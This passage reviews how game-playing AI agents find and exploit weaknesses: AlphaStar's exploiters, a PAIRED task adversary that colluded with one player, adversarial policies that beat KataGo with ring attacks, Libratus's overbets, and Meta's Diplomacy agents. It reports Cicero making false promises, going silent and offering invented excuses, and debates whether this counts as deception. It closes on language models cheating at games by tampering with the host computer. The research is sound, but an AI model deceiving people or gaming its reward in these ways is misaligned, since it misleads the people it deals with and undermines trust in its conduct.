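| Opponents in training | Elo | Worst win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
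| Half latest version, half weighted | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced agents with Elo ratings almost as high as the best method's. But these agents typically lost more often than they won against at least one of their own earlier versions, a weakness that a single rating doesn't show.

Human data mattered more than any choice of opponents. Agents trained without it reached 149 points, below the game's "very easy" bot, which scored 418. Agents trained only by imitation, without reinforcement learning, reached 936.

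DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in five seconds so that it would win by strategy and not by clicking faster than a person can. Loosening the limit unexpectedly made the agents weaker. Doubling it lowered their rating from 1,540 to 1,411, and removing it lowered the rating to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents focused on controlling individual units and learned fewer strategies.

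The number of rock-paper-scissors cycles in the full league indicates whether the main agents were going in circles. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. There were more exploiters than main agents, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The main agents also improved against 17 strategies kept out of their training, including a cannon rush, and the main exploiters became less successful over time. Weaknesses had evidently become harder to find, at least for an exploiter that starts from human play and has 4 billion steps to find one.

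### What people could still exploit

In December 2018, an early AlphaStar beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each. DeepMind used a different agent from the league's best mixture in each game, so a weakness that MaNa found in one game might have been absent in the next. These agents could also see all visible parts of the map at once. MaNa later beat a prototype that had to move a camera as people do, but it had trained for only seven days, so he may not have needed any special trick to win.

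The final version played 90 games online under anonymous accounts, 30 with each race, and won 61. This placed it above 99.8% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. OpenAI had invited the public to look for tricks against its Dota 2 bots, whereas DeepMind's opponents weren't told they were facing AlphaStar. DeepMind ended an earlier round of games when AlphaStar lost its anonymity.

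AlphaStar's known weaknesses are few and vaguely described. TLO, who had joined the project, said AlphaStar didn't always notice everything when he did several things at once, though he considered this a sign of fair play. MaNa told DeepMind that he could still spot some weaknesses, but his published comment doesn't name them. A stricter test would be to freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it, as researchers later did with Go programs.

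### When the agent that sets the task takes sides

An exploiter in AlphaStar's league can earn reward only by winning a match under the same rules as its opponent. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave one of their agents control over the task itself. Their method, PAIRED, trains a learner called the protagonist, a second player called the antagonist, and an adversary that designs the tasks both players attempt. The adversary and the antagonist are each rewarded with an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

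antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

The protagonist learns to make this difference small.

The second player, the antagonist, keeps the adversary from setting impossible tasks. An adversary rewarded only for the protagonist's failures would build mazes with no way to the goal. In PAIRED, the adversary gets no reward for such a maze, because both players score zero, and little for a trivial maze, because both succeed. It gets the most reward for a task that the antagonist can do but the protagonist can't do yet. Protagonists trained this way solved an unfamiliar labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents whose adversary was rewarded only for their failures and 0% for agents trained on random mazes.

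It did not work in a robot control task that Dharna and colleagues describe. The adversary could change the resistance of a simulated robot's joints while the robot was moving. The adversary appeared to tell the two players apart, applying much stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist.

The adversary's reward was the gap between the antagonist's and protagonist's scores, whatever caused it, so the adversary could raise its reward by helping the antagonist and hindering the protagonist. To use invented scores, if both players face the same moderate resistance, the antagonist might score 60 and the protagonist 50, which earns the adversary 10. If the adversary instead helps the antagonist score 90 and holds the protagonist to 10, it earns 80. The protagonist then gets tasks that may be impossible, which the antagonist was supposed to prevent.

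Giving the adversary and the antagonist separate rewards may not solve the problem, because PAIRED relies on their alliance. Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist minimizes its worst-case regret at equilibrium, assuming that the adversary and antagonist jointly choose their best response to it. In the mazes, versions without a fixed antagonist performed worse. But their definition of regret also assumes that the protagonist and antagonist face the same conditions, and in the robot task they apparently didn't.

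Dharna and colleagues list the case as an example of a flawed reward. One could equally call it an environment exploit, because the designers meant both players to get the same task but the software did not enforce this.

Nobody fully knows how the adversary recognised the players. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once the players had learned to move differently, the robot's current position and motion may have been enough to tell them apart. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions that its ally could recognise.

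The robot experiment that Dennis and colleagues published made this collusion impossible. The adversary pushed on the joints of a one-legged hopping robot, but it observed only the time step and applied the same forces to both players. PAIRED kept the task solvable, while an adversary rewarded only for the robot's failure drove the robot's reward to zero. The paper does not present these restrictions as a response to the collusion, so it's unclear whether the failed attempt led to them.

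## Go programs beaten by agents trained to exploit them

DeepMind trained exploiters alongside AlphaStar so that its main agents would learn to resist them. Exploiters can also test an agent after its training is over. Researchers freeze the agent, called the victim, and train a second agent, the adversary, solely to beat it. Because the victim no longer learns, the adversary can look for a best response to it.

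The adversary's results set a minimum for the victim's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent would earn against the victim than against perfect play. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1, and the players take each side equally often. Two perfect players would then average 0, while an adversary that wins 97% of its games averages 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. A policy at a Nash equilibrium would have an exploitability of 0. A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because a better adversary may exist.

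### A blocker that wins by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained through self-play. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, the victim was a humanoid runner trying to cross a finish line, and the adversary was a humanoid blocker trying to stop it. The adversary earned reward only at the end of each game and trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victim.

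The adversary fell to the ground and lay in a contorted position instead of learning to block. The runner usually fell over too, although the two never touched. The adversary won 86% of games, while a normal blocker won 47%.

Gleave and colleagues tested how the adversary was winning by hiding it from the runner, replacing its position in the runner's observations with a typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games but did worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

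A blocker that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone doesn't explain the result. Training had found particular postures that disrupted this runner. In a sumo game, where a player who falls loses at once, the adversary couldn't lie down, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but two others did better against it.

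Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the adversary, whose win rate dropped to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had, by lying where the runner would trip over it.

These robots were not very good at their games, which might have explained their weaknesses. Researchers could test this explanation in Go, where the best programs play far better than any person.

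### Groups, liberties and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. In the version relevant here, players score a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point that only their stones enclose.

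Go players call a group dead when it can no longer escape capture, and they often leave dead enemy groups on the board. Human players agree at the end of the game which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Rules for computer play usually omit this step.

KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, learned Go through self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, each of which is roughly one position examined. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 visits per move.

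An adversary that starts from random play would lose every game to KataGo and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. Later they gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used. When the adversary planned its moves, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. This requires running the network but not inspecting its internals.

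### Beating KataGo by getting it to pass

Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounded them. KataGo then passed and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have considered the scattered stones dead, but the stones were still on the board, so the empty areas they touched counted for neither player. The adversary's corner contained no enemy stones, so it counted in full.

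KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average.

KataGo lost under rules it had trained on, so this is a blind spot in KataGo and not a flaw in the environment. Its network receives the scoring rules as input, and the rules in these games were at least as common in its training as any others. Many Go players would still call the loss a technicality, since under human rules the players would remove the scattered stones and KataGo would win easily. KataGo has optional settings for playing the human way, but Wang and colleagues said they had switched them off.

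The objection is still partly valid, because the passing attack reveals little about how well KataGo fights for territory. Exploiting the weakness also took no skill against one earlier version of KataGo, which, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed its stones at random. With a search of just 32 visits per move, the newer version could resist the trained adversary.

Wang and colleagues fixed the problem by hand-coding a rule that stops KataGo from passing while further moves could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. But the rule created a new weakness in positions called seki, where whoever moves first in a shared area loses stones there, so both players should pass. Another adversary learned to set up these positions, where the rule forced KataGo to make the losing move.

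### A ring that KataGo thinks is safe

Wang and colleagues next trained an adversary from scratch against KataGo with the passing rule in place. This adversary learned to capture a large group of KataGo's stones, which wins under any scoring rules, so its wins did not depend on a technicality. It also beat KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
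|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, although an earlier version that took 7.6% was nearly as good.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, analysed the games. In a typical game, the adversary plays so badly that KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary starts a small group that looks dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounds it with stones that later join into a ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. In most of the games that the adversary won,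 KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

Wu suggested that the network counts the ring's liberties more than once. A group can stretch across the whole board, so the network has to combine information from distant stones, and it may do this by passing counts from each stone to its neighbours. The counting stops at the ends of an open chain, but in a ring the count can return to where it started and include the same liberties again. If a ring has five liberties and the count goes round twice, the network gets ten, so KataGo plays as if the adversary needed ten moves to capture the ring instead of five.

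Wu wrote in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that such a simple method would work in more than 99.9% of cases, and that self-play therefore provides little training signal for learning a better one. He was more than 70% confident that this was broadly the explanation. Wang and colleagues found evidence consistent with it. They took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones to break it, without affecting which groups were safe or what the best move was. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently, and the difference inside the network was concentrated in a few components.

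### What more search can do

The falling win rates in the table show that search helps. Pelrine picked ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake at 1,600 visits per move. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them.

But the adversary also adapted to search. Against a victim with little search, the victim's decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. After the adversary trained against victims with more search, the average rose to 8.4 moves, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the threat. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, went back to the last position in each that KataGo could have won, and let it search with a billion visits. It chose a losing move all five times.

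### Beginners beat the adversary

A team member who was new to Go beat both adversaries. The ring-building one played more than 2,300 games against the public on the online server KGS, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Novices can therefore beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats novices, which is the kind of rock-paper-scissors cycle that AlphaStar's league was supposed to prevent.

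The cycle is also the best evidence that the adversary exploits a particular weakness, since a stronger all-round player would beat novices too. However, the adversary planned its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, which may have contributed to its losses. Wang and colleagues doubted that better predictions would have helped much, because the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

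As the adversary trained, it got worse at beating one very early version of KataGo, even though later versions were far stronger. Pelrine thought this was because the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save its large group.

People can learn the attack too. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine played the strongest bot on KGS without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games. The bot was a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading Go programs. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never trained against, but both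 rates are far higher than the best humans manage in normal play.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. The crowd in Seattle had needed only days to find the Dota 2 bot's weaknesses. A player is probably much less likely to build a ring around their own dead stones by accident, and then win with it, than to lure a few creeps away.

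### Three attempts at a defence

Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games (initially 0.08%) has started from positions with a ring attack already under way. Wu spent hours choosing these positions and adding variants, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a new version of KataGo that used 1,600 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits. It still built rings, but along one side of the board instead of in a corner.

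In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences by training new adversaries against each. The 27% result in the table comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defended program | Type of attack | Program's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
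| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with many stones left open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Program with a transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

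The win rates don't rank the defences, because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time and the programs are not equally strong.

**Training on attack positions.** KataGo's developers added positions from the attacks on the December 2023 version to the training data for the May 2024 version. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the May 2024 version with a new adversary, which built a larger, longer ring of stones.

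In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and expects to take one back. But the recapture would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which Go's superko rule forbids. This brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the research, looked at the network's raw output and concluded that it had not learned that superko matters here. The same shape occurs in ordinary games, where it is nearly always harmless. The attack weakens as KataGo searches more, probably because the mistake shows up within two or three moves.

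Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of games against that adversary when it used 256 visits. The adversary then trained until it could beat KataGo again or its computing budget ran out. All nine adversaries attacked rings of stones, which differed in size, location and what they enclosed. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn each one almost separately.

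The fairest test used another adversary that had played no part in the nine rounds. It was trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the training had given KataGo some protection when combined with search. The final adversary of the nine rounds, which had trained for longer, still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

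KataGo and the other affected programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Wu thought this might be part of the problem. A transformer can compare any two points on the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with one. It reached about the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. An adversary that had trained further against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

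This suggests that convolution is not the only cause, though a much deeper transformer might do better. The other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn about them, fits all the results so far. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because an opponent that misjudges rings as KataGo does is unlikely to build one.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, reported a more encouraging result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 of the adversary's recorded games, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 24% for this network, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional one. But they didn't train a new adversary against it, and KataGo had lost to a new attack even after learning to resist the original one almost completely.

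### The price of an attack

The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. The original adversary needed about 1,200 days on one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research, to win 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that it would take about 10,000 days on the same processor to win 90% of games against the May 2023 version. Attacks on KataGo might therefore come to require an impractical amount of computing even if they remain possible.

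Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes little computing, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence in their nine rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method called MADRID, which searches for situations that a policy handles badly instead of training an adversary. Such a situation may never arise in play, however. Wang and colleagues, for example, built a position by hand in which Black can always win by a simple strategy, yet KataGo lost 40% of games as Black against itself. To exploit this weakness, an opponent would still have to get KataGo into that position.

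Another possibility is to replace plain self-play with a varied population of agents, as in AlphaStar's league. Tseng and colleagues suggested this but did not try it on Go.

According to KataGo's update log, its first official release with transformer support came out in July 2026, after these tests. Its self-play began switching to transformers in late August, and by mid-September its strongest reliably rated network was a transformer. The log includes gains in strength and efficiency but nothing about ring attacks. The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't establish whether the new networks would withstand a newly trained adversary. Their own transformer did not, but it had far less training than KataGo and had never been trained on ring positions.

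## Bluffing, signalling and silence in poker and Diplomacy

KataGo lost its stones in Go, where both players can see the whole board. Poker players hide their cards, and players of the board game Diplomacy hide their plans, so playing either game well often means misleading an opponent. An agent that does this may look faulty or dishonest when it is playing well.

### Libratus and the overbet

In January 2017 a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands of poker in 20 days against four professionals. The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, which has two players and four rounds of betting. Each player holds two private cards, shares up to five others with the opponent, and may bet any amount up to all their chips. The opponent then calls by matching the bet, raises it, or folds and gives up the pot. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus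 beat all four professionals, winning an average of 147 big blinds per 1,000 hands. A big blind is a forced bet at the start of a hand.

People usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, but Libratus sometimes made much larger bets, called overbets. In a public question session that December, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said its bets ranged from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Noam Brown later recalled even larger bets, of about $10,000 into a $100 pot. He said that a professional holding the second-best possible hand might think for five minutes about whether to call. The professionals lost even though they received a list every evening of all the hands Libratus had held that day.

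Strong players had avoided overbets partly because bad players make them for no reason. After the match, the professionals said they would overbet more, and Brown says overbets have become much more popular in high-stakes games.

### Why a balanced overbet pays

A simplified final round shows why overbets work. The pot is $100. The bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the opponent has a hand that beats only the worthless one. If the bettor bets B dollars, an opponent who calls risks B to win 100 + B. When a share b of the bets are bluffs, calling earns the opponent on average

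b(100 + B) − (1 − b)B,

which is zero when b = B/(100 + 2B). With this share of bluffs, the opponent does equally well by calling or folding, and each bet earns the bettor $100 on average either way.

A larger bet makes calling riskier, so the bettor can bluff more often. For example, a bettor who has the unbeatable hand 30% of the time can bluff with just enough worthless hands that the opponent does equally well by calling or folding, and give up the pot with the rest.

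| Bet into a $100 pot | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the opponent should call | Bettor's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 25% | 67% | $40 |
| $100 | 33% | 50% | $45 |
| $1,000 | 48% | 9% | $57 |

The third column shows how often the opponent has to call to make bluffing unprofitable. If the bettor overbet only with unbeatable hands, an opponent who noticed would always fold, and the bettor would win just $30 on average. If the bettor bluffed more than shown in the table, the opponent could profit by always calling. The example assumes that the opponent can't hold the best hand; overbets are much riskier when the opponent might. Brown stressed that overbets work only in the right spots and with the right balance of hands.

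A balanced bluff misleads the opponent about one hand, but it still works against an opponent who understands the strategy. Brown told the research company Imbue that his poker work aimed for an equilibrium that opponents couldn't beat even if they knew the program's policy.

### How Libratus found its strategy

Libratus combined regret minimisation with search and used no records of human play. Dharna and colleagues describe it as based on a neural network, but in the original paper Brown and Sandholm mention a neural network only in DeepStack, a rival poker program.

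In regret minimisation, the program plays against itself and works out what the actions it didn't choose would have earned. An action's regret is how much more it would have earned than the program's average at that point, added up over the games played so far. Suppose folding, calling and raising would have earned 0, 2 and 4 in the first game, and the program chooses each equally often. Its average is 2, so the regrets are −2, 0 and 2, and it will raise more often next time. Over many games the average regret approaches zero, and in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium.

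The full game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many to go through even once. Libratus therefore first solved a simplified version that grouped similar bets and, in the later rounds, similar hands. A later paper, *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), describes the result as a lookup table for the first half of the game. From the third betting round, Libratus calculated a more detailed strategy during play, and it recalculated whenever the opponent made a bet that the simplified game didn't include. In a small poker game, Brown and Sandholm found that a program that rounded such bets to the nearest included size could lose 1.465 big blinds per hand to a perfect opponent, while one that recalculated could lose only 0.119.

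The developers had given Libratus a list of bet sizes, most of them based on what earlier poker programs often used, and the program worked out when to use each one. Because the developers had made very large bets available, the overbets were unanticipated mainly by the professionals.

Dharna and colleagues take the overbets as a sign that a strong enough system will exploit patterns in human expectations. But Brown and Sandholm write that Libratus made almost no attempt to exploit its opponents, because doing so would have exposed it to exploitation. Overnight, it used the professionals' most common bet sizes only to decide which gaps in its own strategy to fill, so the professionals were in effect doing the job of AlphaStar's exploiters.

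### Diplomacy and the limits of self-play

In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers of 1901 and compete for 34 supply centres. They write orders for their armies and fleets in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, and an attack usually needs more support than the defence, so players rarely get far alone. Before each round of orders they negotiate in private, but nothing obliges them to keep their promises.

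A player who gains 18 centres wins outright, but most games end earlier. In Meta's experiments with messages, each player's score in those games was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. A player with ten centres scored four times as much as one with five, which gave players good reason to turn on an ally at the right moment.

Self-play can in principle find an unbeatable policy for heads-up poker, but it has no such guarantee when players need to cooperate. Copies of an agent may settle on conventions that people don't share. Meta's researchers trained an agent that was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people.

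They therefore made their agents balance winning against playing like a person. If people choose an action with probability τ and its expected score is Q, the agent's probability of choosing it is proportional to

τ × e^(Q/λ),

where λ (lambda) sets how closely it follows human play. Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, although the second scores 0.1 more on average. With λ at 0.1, the agent chooses the second action 23% of the time. With λ at 0.02, it does so 94% of the time. An agent of this kind can thus pick up human habits and still depart from them when enough is at stake.

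### Diplodocus

Meta's Diplodocus plays a version of Diplomacy without messages. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 200-game tournament in which two Diplodocus agents played with 62 people. Both agents had higher average scores than any other player with more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating.

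Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's other Diplomacy agent, described some of Diplodocus's strategies to Dharna and colleagues. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but Diplodocus built fleets and attacked Scandinavia. Fleets can do little to defend Germany, so its border with France was weak. Most French players did not attack, because they didn't see a naval Germany as a threat. In another game Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland, so it could not build new units. It later retook the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

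Diplodocus's signals also misled Zijlstra, who was playing Austria while it played Italy. It moved into one of his home centres, which players often treat as an act of war, but then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his. These support orders had no tactical use and seemed to be an offer of cooperation. When Zijlstra started cooperating and left himself slightly open, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Like the Dota 2 bot's baiting, this worked because it drew an opponent into a vulnerable position, but Diplodocus did it by looking friendly instead of weak.

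The moves alone don't show whether Diplodocus was planning the attack when it sent the signals. People commonly use useless supports to offer an alliance in games without messages, so Diplodocus may have learned the signal from human games and attacked later because an opening appeared. Either way, the strategy was legal and served the goal Meta had set.

Zijlstra now fights harder for safe areas such as Scandinavia when he is under attack, instead of defending his home centres first. He suspects the full German opening would raise his average score, but he still doesn't play it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Diplodocus maximises its average score regardless of how much its results vary.

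### How Cicero decided what to write

Meta's other agent, Cicero, plays the full game and negotiates in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how it combines planning, writing and filtering.

Cicero's planner predicts what every other player will do, given the board and the conversations so far, then chooses Cicero's own orders. For each player Cicero might write to, it also picks orders for that player to give, from among those the player is likely to accept. Cicero's orders and the other player's together form what Meta called an intent. The planner recalculates the intent every time Cicero sends or receives a message.

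A language model then writes candidate messages that fit the intent. It learned by imitating nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. To link messages to honest plans, Meta labelled each one with the orders it implied. When training the model that produced these labels, Meta left out the 5% of turns in which players were most likely to have lied. It identified these turns by estimating how likely the next message was to be a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

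Finally, several filters remove bad messages. One removes nonsense, and another removes messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely, which should catch false promises. A third estimates how each message would change the recipient's behaviour and removes those that would hurt Cicero, such as one warning the recipient of Cicero's attack.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. Meta told the players only afterwards that one of them had been an AI.

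### Falling silent and making excuses

Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero stopped writing to players it planned to attack. An honest message would have revealed the plan, and a friendly one would have been false. Cicero also sometimes went silent when an ally rejected its plan and suggested a worse one. According to Zijlstra, Cicero generated honest messages, but the filter for strategic value rejected them all.

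The technical description supports only part of this. According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), the value filter removed the worst three of eight candidate messages, and only when the candidates differed enough in value. It could not have silenced Cicero by itself, though other filters may have removed the other five.

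A separate model decided when Cicero wrote and to whom, and it probably contributed too. It had learned from human games and did not see Cicero's plans. Meta added a rule that made Cicero write to players it planned to cooperate with. After the first two game years, no such rule applied to players it planned to attack. Its silence towards them was therefore partly built in, and Brown and colleagues wrote that good communication in Diplomacy "exercises discretion".

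If Cicero was still working with the player it had ignored, it often opened the next round by apologising and saying that it hadn't seen the message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Meta had not planned this. Players often accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, provided that Cicero didn't use it on them repeatedly. Zijlstra supposed that the behaviour came from the training data, where people often write such things after a silence.

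The filter against false promises could not reliably stop these excuses, because it compared messages with Cicero's orders for the current turn and not with what had happened earlier. It also missed some false promises. In a test on 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, 20 contradicted the plan, and the filter caught 65% of those and missed the other seven.

### Whether Cicero deceived

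Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, reviewed Cicero's published games and called it "an expert liar". Patterns published the final version of the paper in May 2024 (Live Science, *'Master of deception'*). *AI Deception* defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, which does not require an AI to have beliefs or aims of its own. It also counts poker bluffs and AlphaStar's use of troop movements as a distraction as deception under this definition.

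In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England, a human player, if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Meta had presented Cicero as an advance in cooperative AI. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and acknowledged that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Mike Lewis, a member of the team, wrote in 2022 that Cicero would never intentionally backstab other players, but sometimes changed its mind.

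Park and colleagues reply that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero was already plotting with Germany when it made its promise to England. The LessWrong essay *we need to talk about cicero* points out that Lewis's explanation is still technically possible, since Cicero recalculated its plan after every message and each message could have matched its plan at that moment. The essay's author finds this an absurd way to think about deception, because a plan that changes every few seconds is hardly an intention. A simpler explanation may be that Cicero's promise was about what it would do if someone invaded, and a filter that checks only the current turn's orders may not flag such a promise.

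The essay also criticises Park and colleagues for treating every broken commitment as dishonest, since people can have good reasons to change their plans. Its author still thinks Cicero could not have won so much through honesty alone, but experiments in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) cast doubt on this. In these experiments, copies of Cicero played each other using different kinds of messages. Compared with random messages, the best kind gained a player only 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. People may respond to messages more than copies of Cicero do, but Cicero's strength evidently came mostly from its moves.

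Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games in which people knew that Cicero was playing, and it won 20 of them. Players suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages but in only 7.1% of those from other people. Yet by the researchers' measure, Cicero broke commitments less often, in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. The software that detected broken commitments was right only about half the time, so these two rates are rough. People also lied more to Cicero than to each other, marking about 5% of their messages to it as lies and 2% of those to other people. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

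Whether Cicero deceived people depends largely on how deception is defined. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies it as deceptive because of what it led others to believe, while accepting that its developers neither wanted nor expected this. By that standard, the North Sea promise and the excuses were deceptive. It is much less clear that Cicero had learned to deceive because deception helped it win.

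### Telling a learned strategy from imitation

Cicero's reinforcement learning never rewarded it for making excuses. Meta used self-play to train Cicero to estimate how good a position is, but left out conversations because simulating them would have taken too much computation. The language model learned only to imitate messages people had written. Its excuse about a girlfriend is probably an example of this imitation, since Brown and colleagues knew that the model invented details about its personal life and had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. A LessWrong commenter quoted in the essay suggested that even a promise to keep troops out of a region may just be what winning players tend to write in that position.

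However, imitation may not be the whole explanation, because the value filter favours messages that make the recipient act in Cicero's interest. If the language model generated both an excuse and an honest admission, the filter could remove the admission. Cicero would then be using a human phrase strategically, although it had not been trained by reward to do so.

Researchers could test whether Cicero's excuses are pure imitation by running the same positions with the value filter on and off. If they are, they should appear equally often both times. Researchers could also compare Cicero with the people it learned from. If it made excuses more often than they did in similar situations, especially when a deceived ally was worth more, imitation alone would not explain it. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's own value estimates to find proposals in which deception is likely, and this method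 might help with the second comparison.

The best evidence about Cicero's broken promises would be its plan when it wrote each message. A promise that contradicted the plan was false when Cicero made it, while one that matched the plan but was later broken fits Lewis's explanation. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded Cicero's plans, but used them to measure persuasion. They identified broken commitments by comparing messages with the final orders, which cannot distinguish a false promise from a change of plan.

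## Language models that cheat at games

Cicero's language model wrote messages, while a separate planner chose the moves. Newer language models often do both, taking a description of the game as input and returning a move. They are trained on text about rules, strategies and cheating before they play their first game. Many can also open files and run programs on the computer that hosts the game, so they can interfere with the game by means other than making moves.

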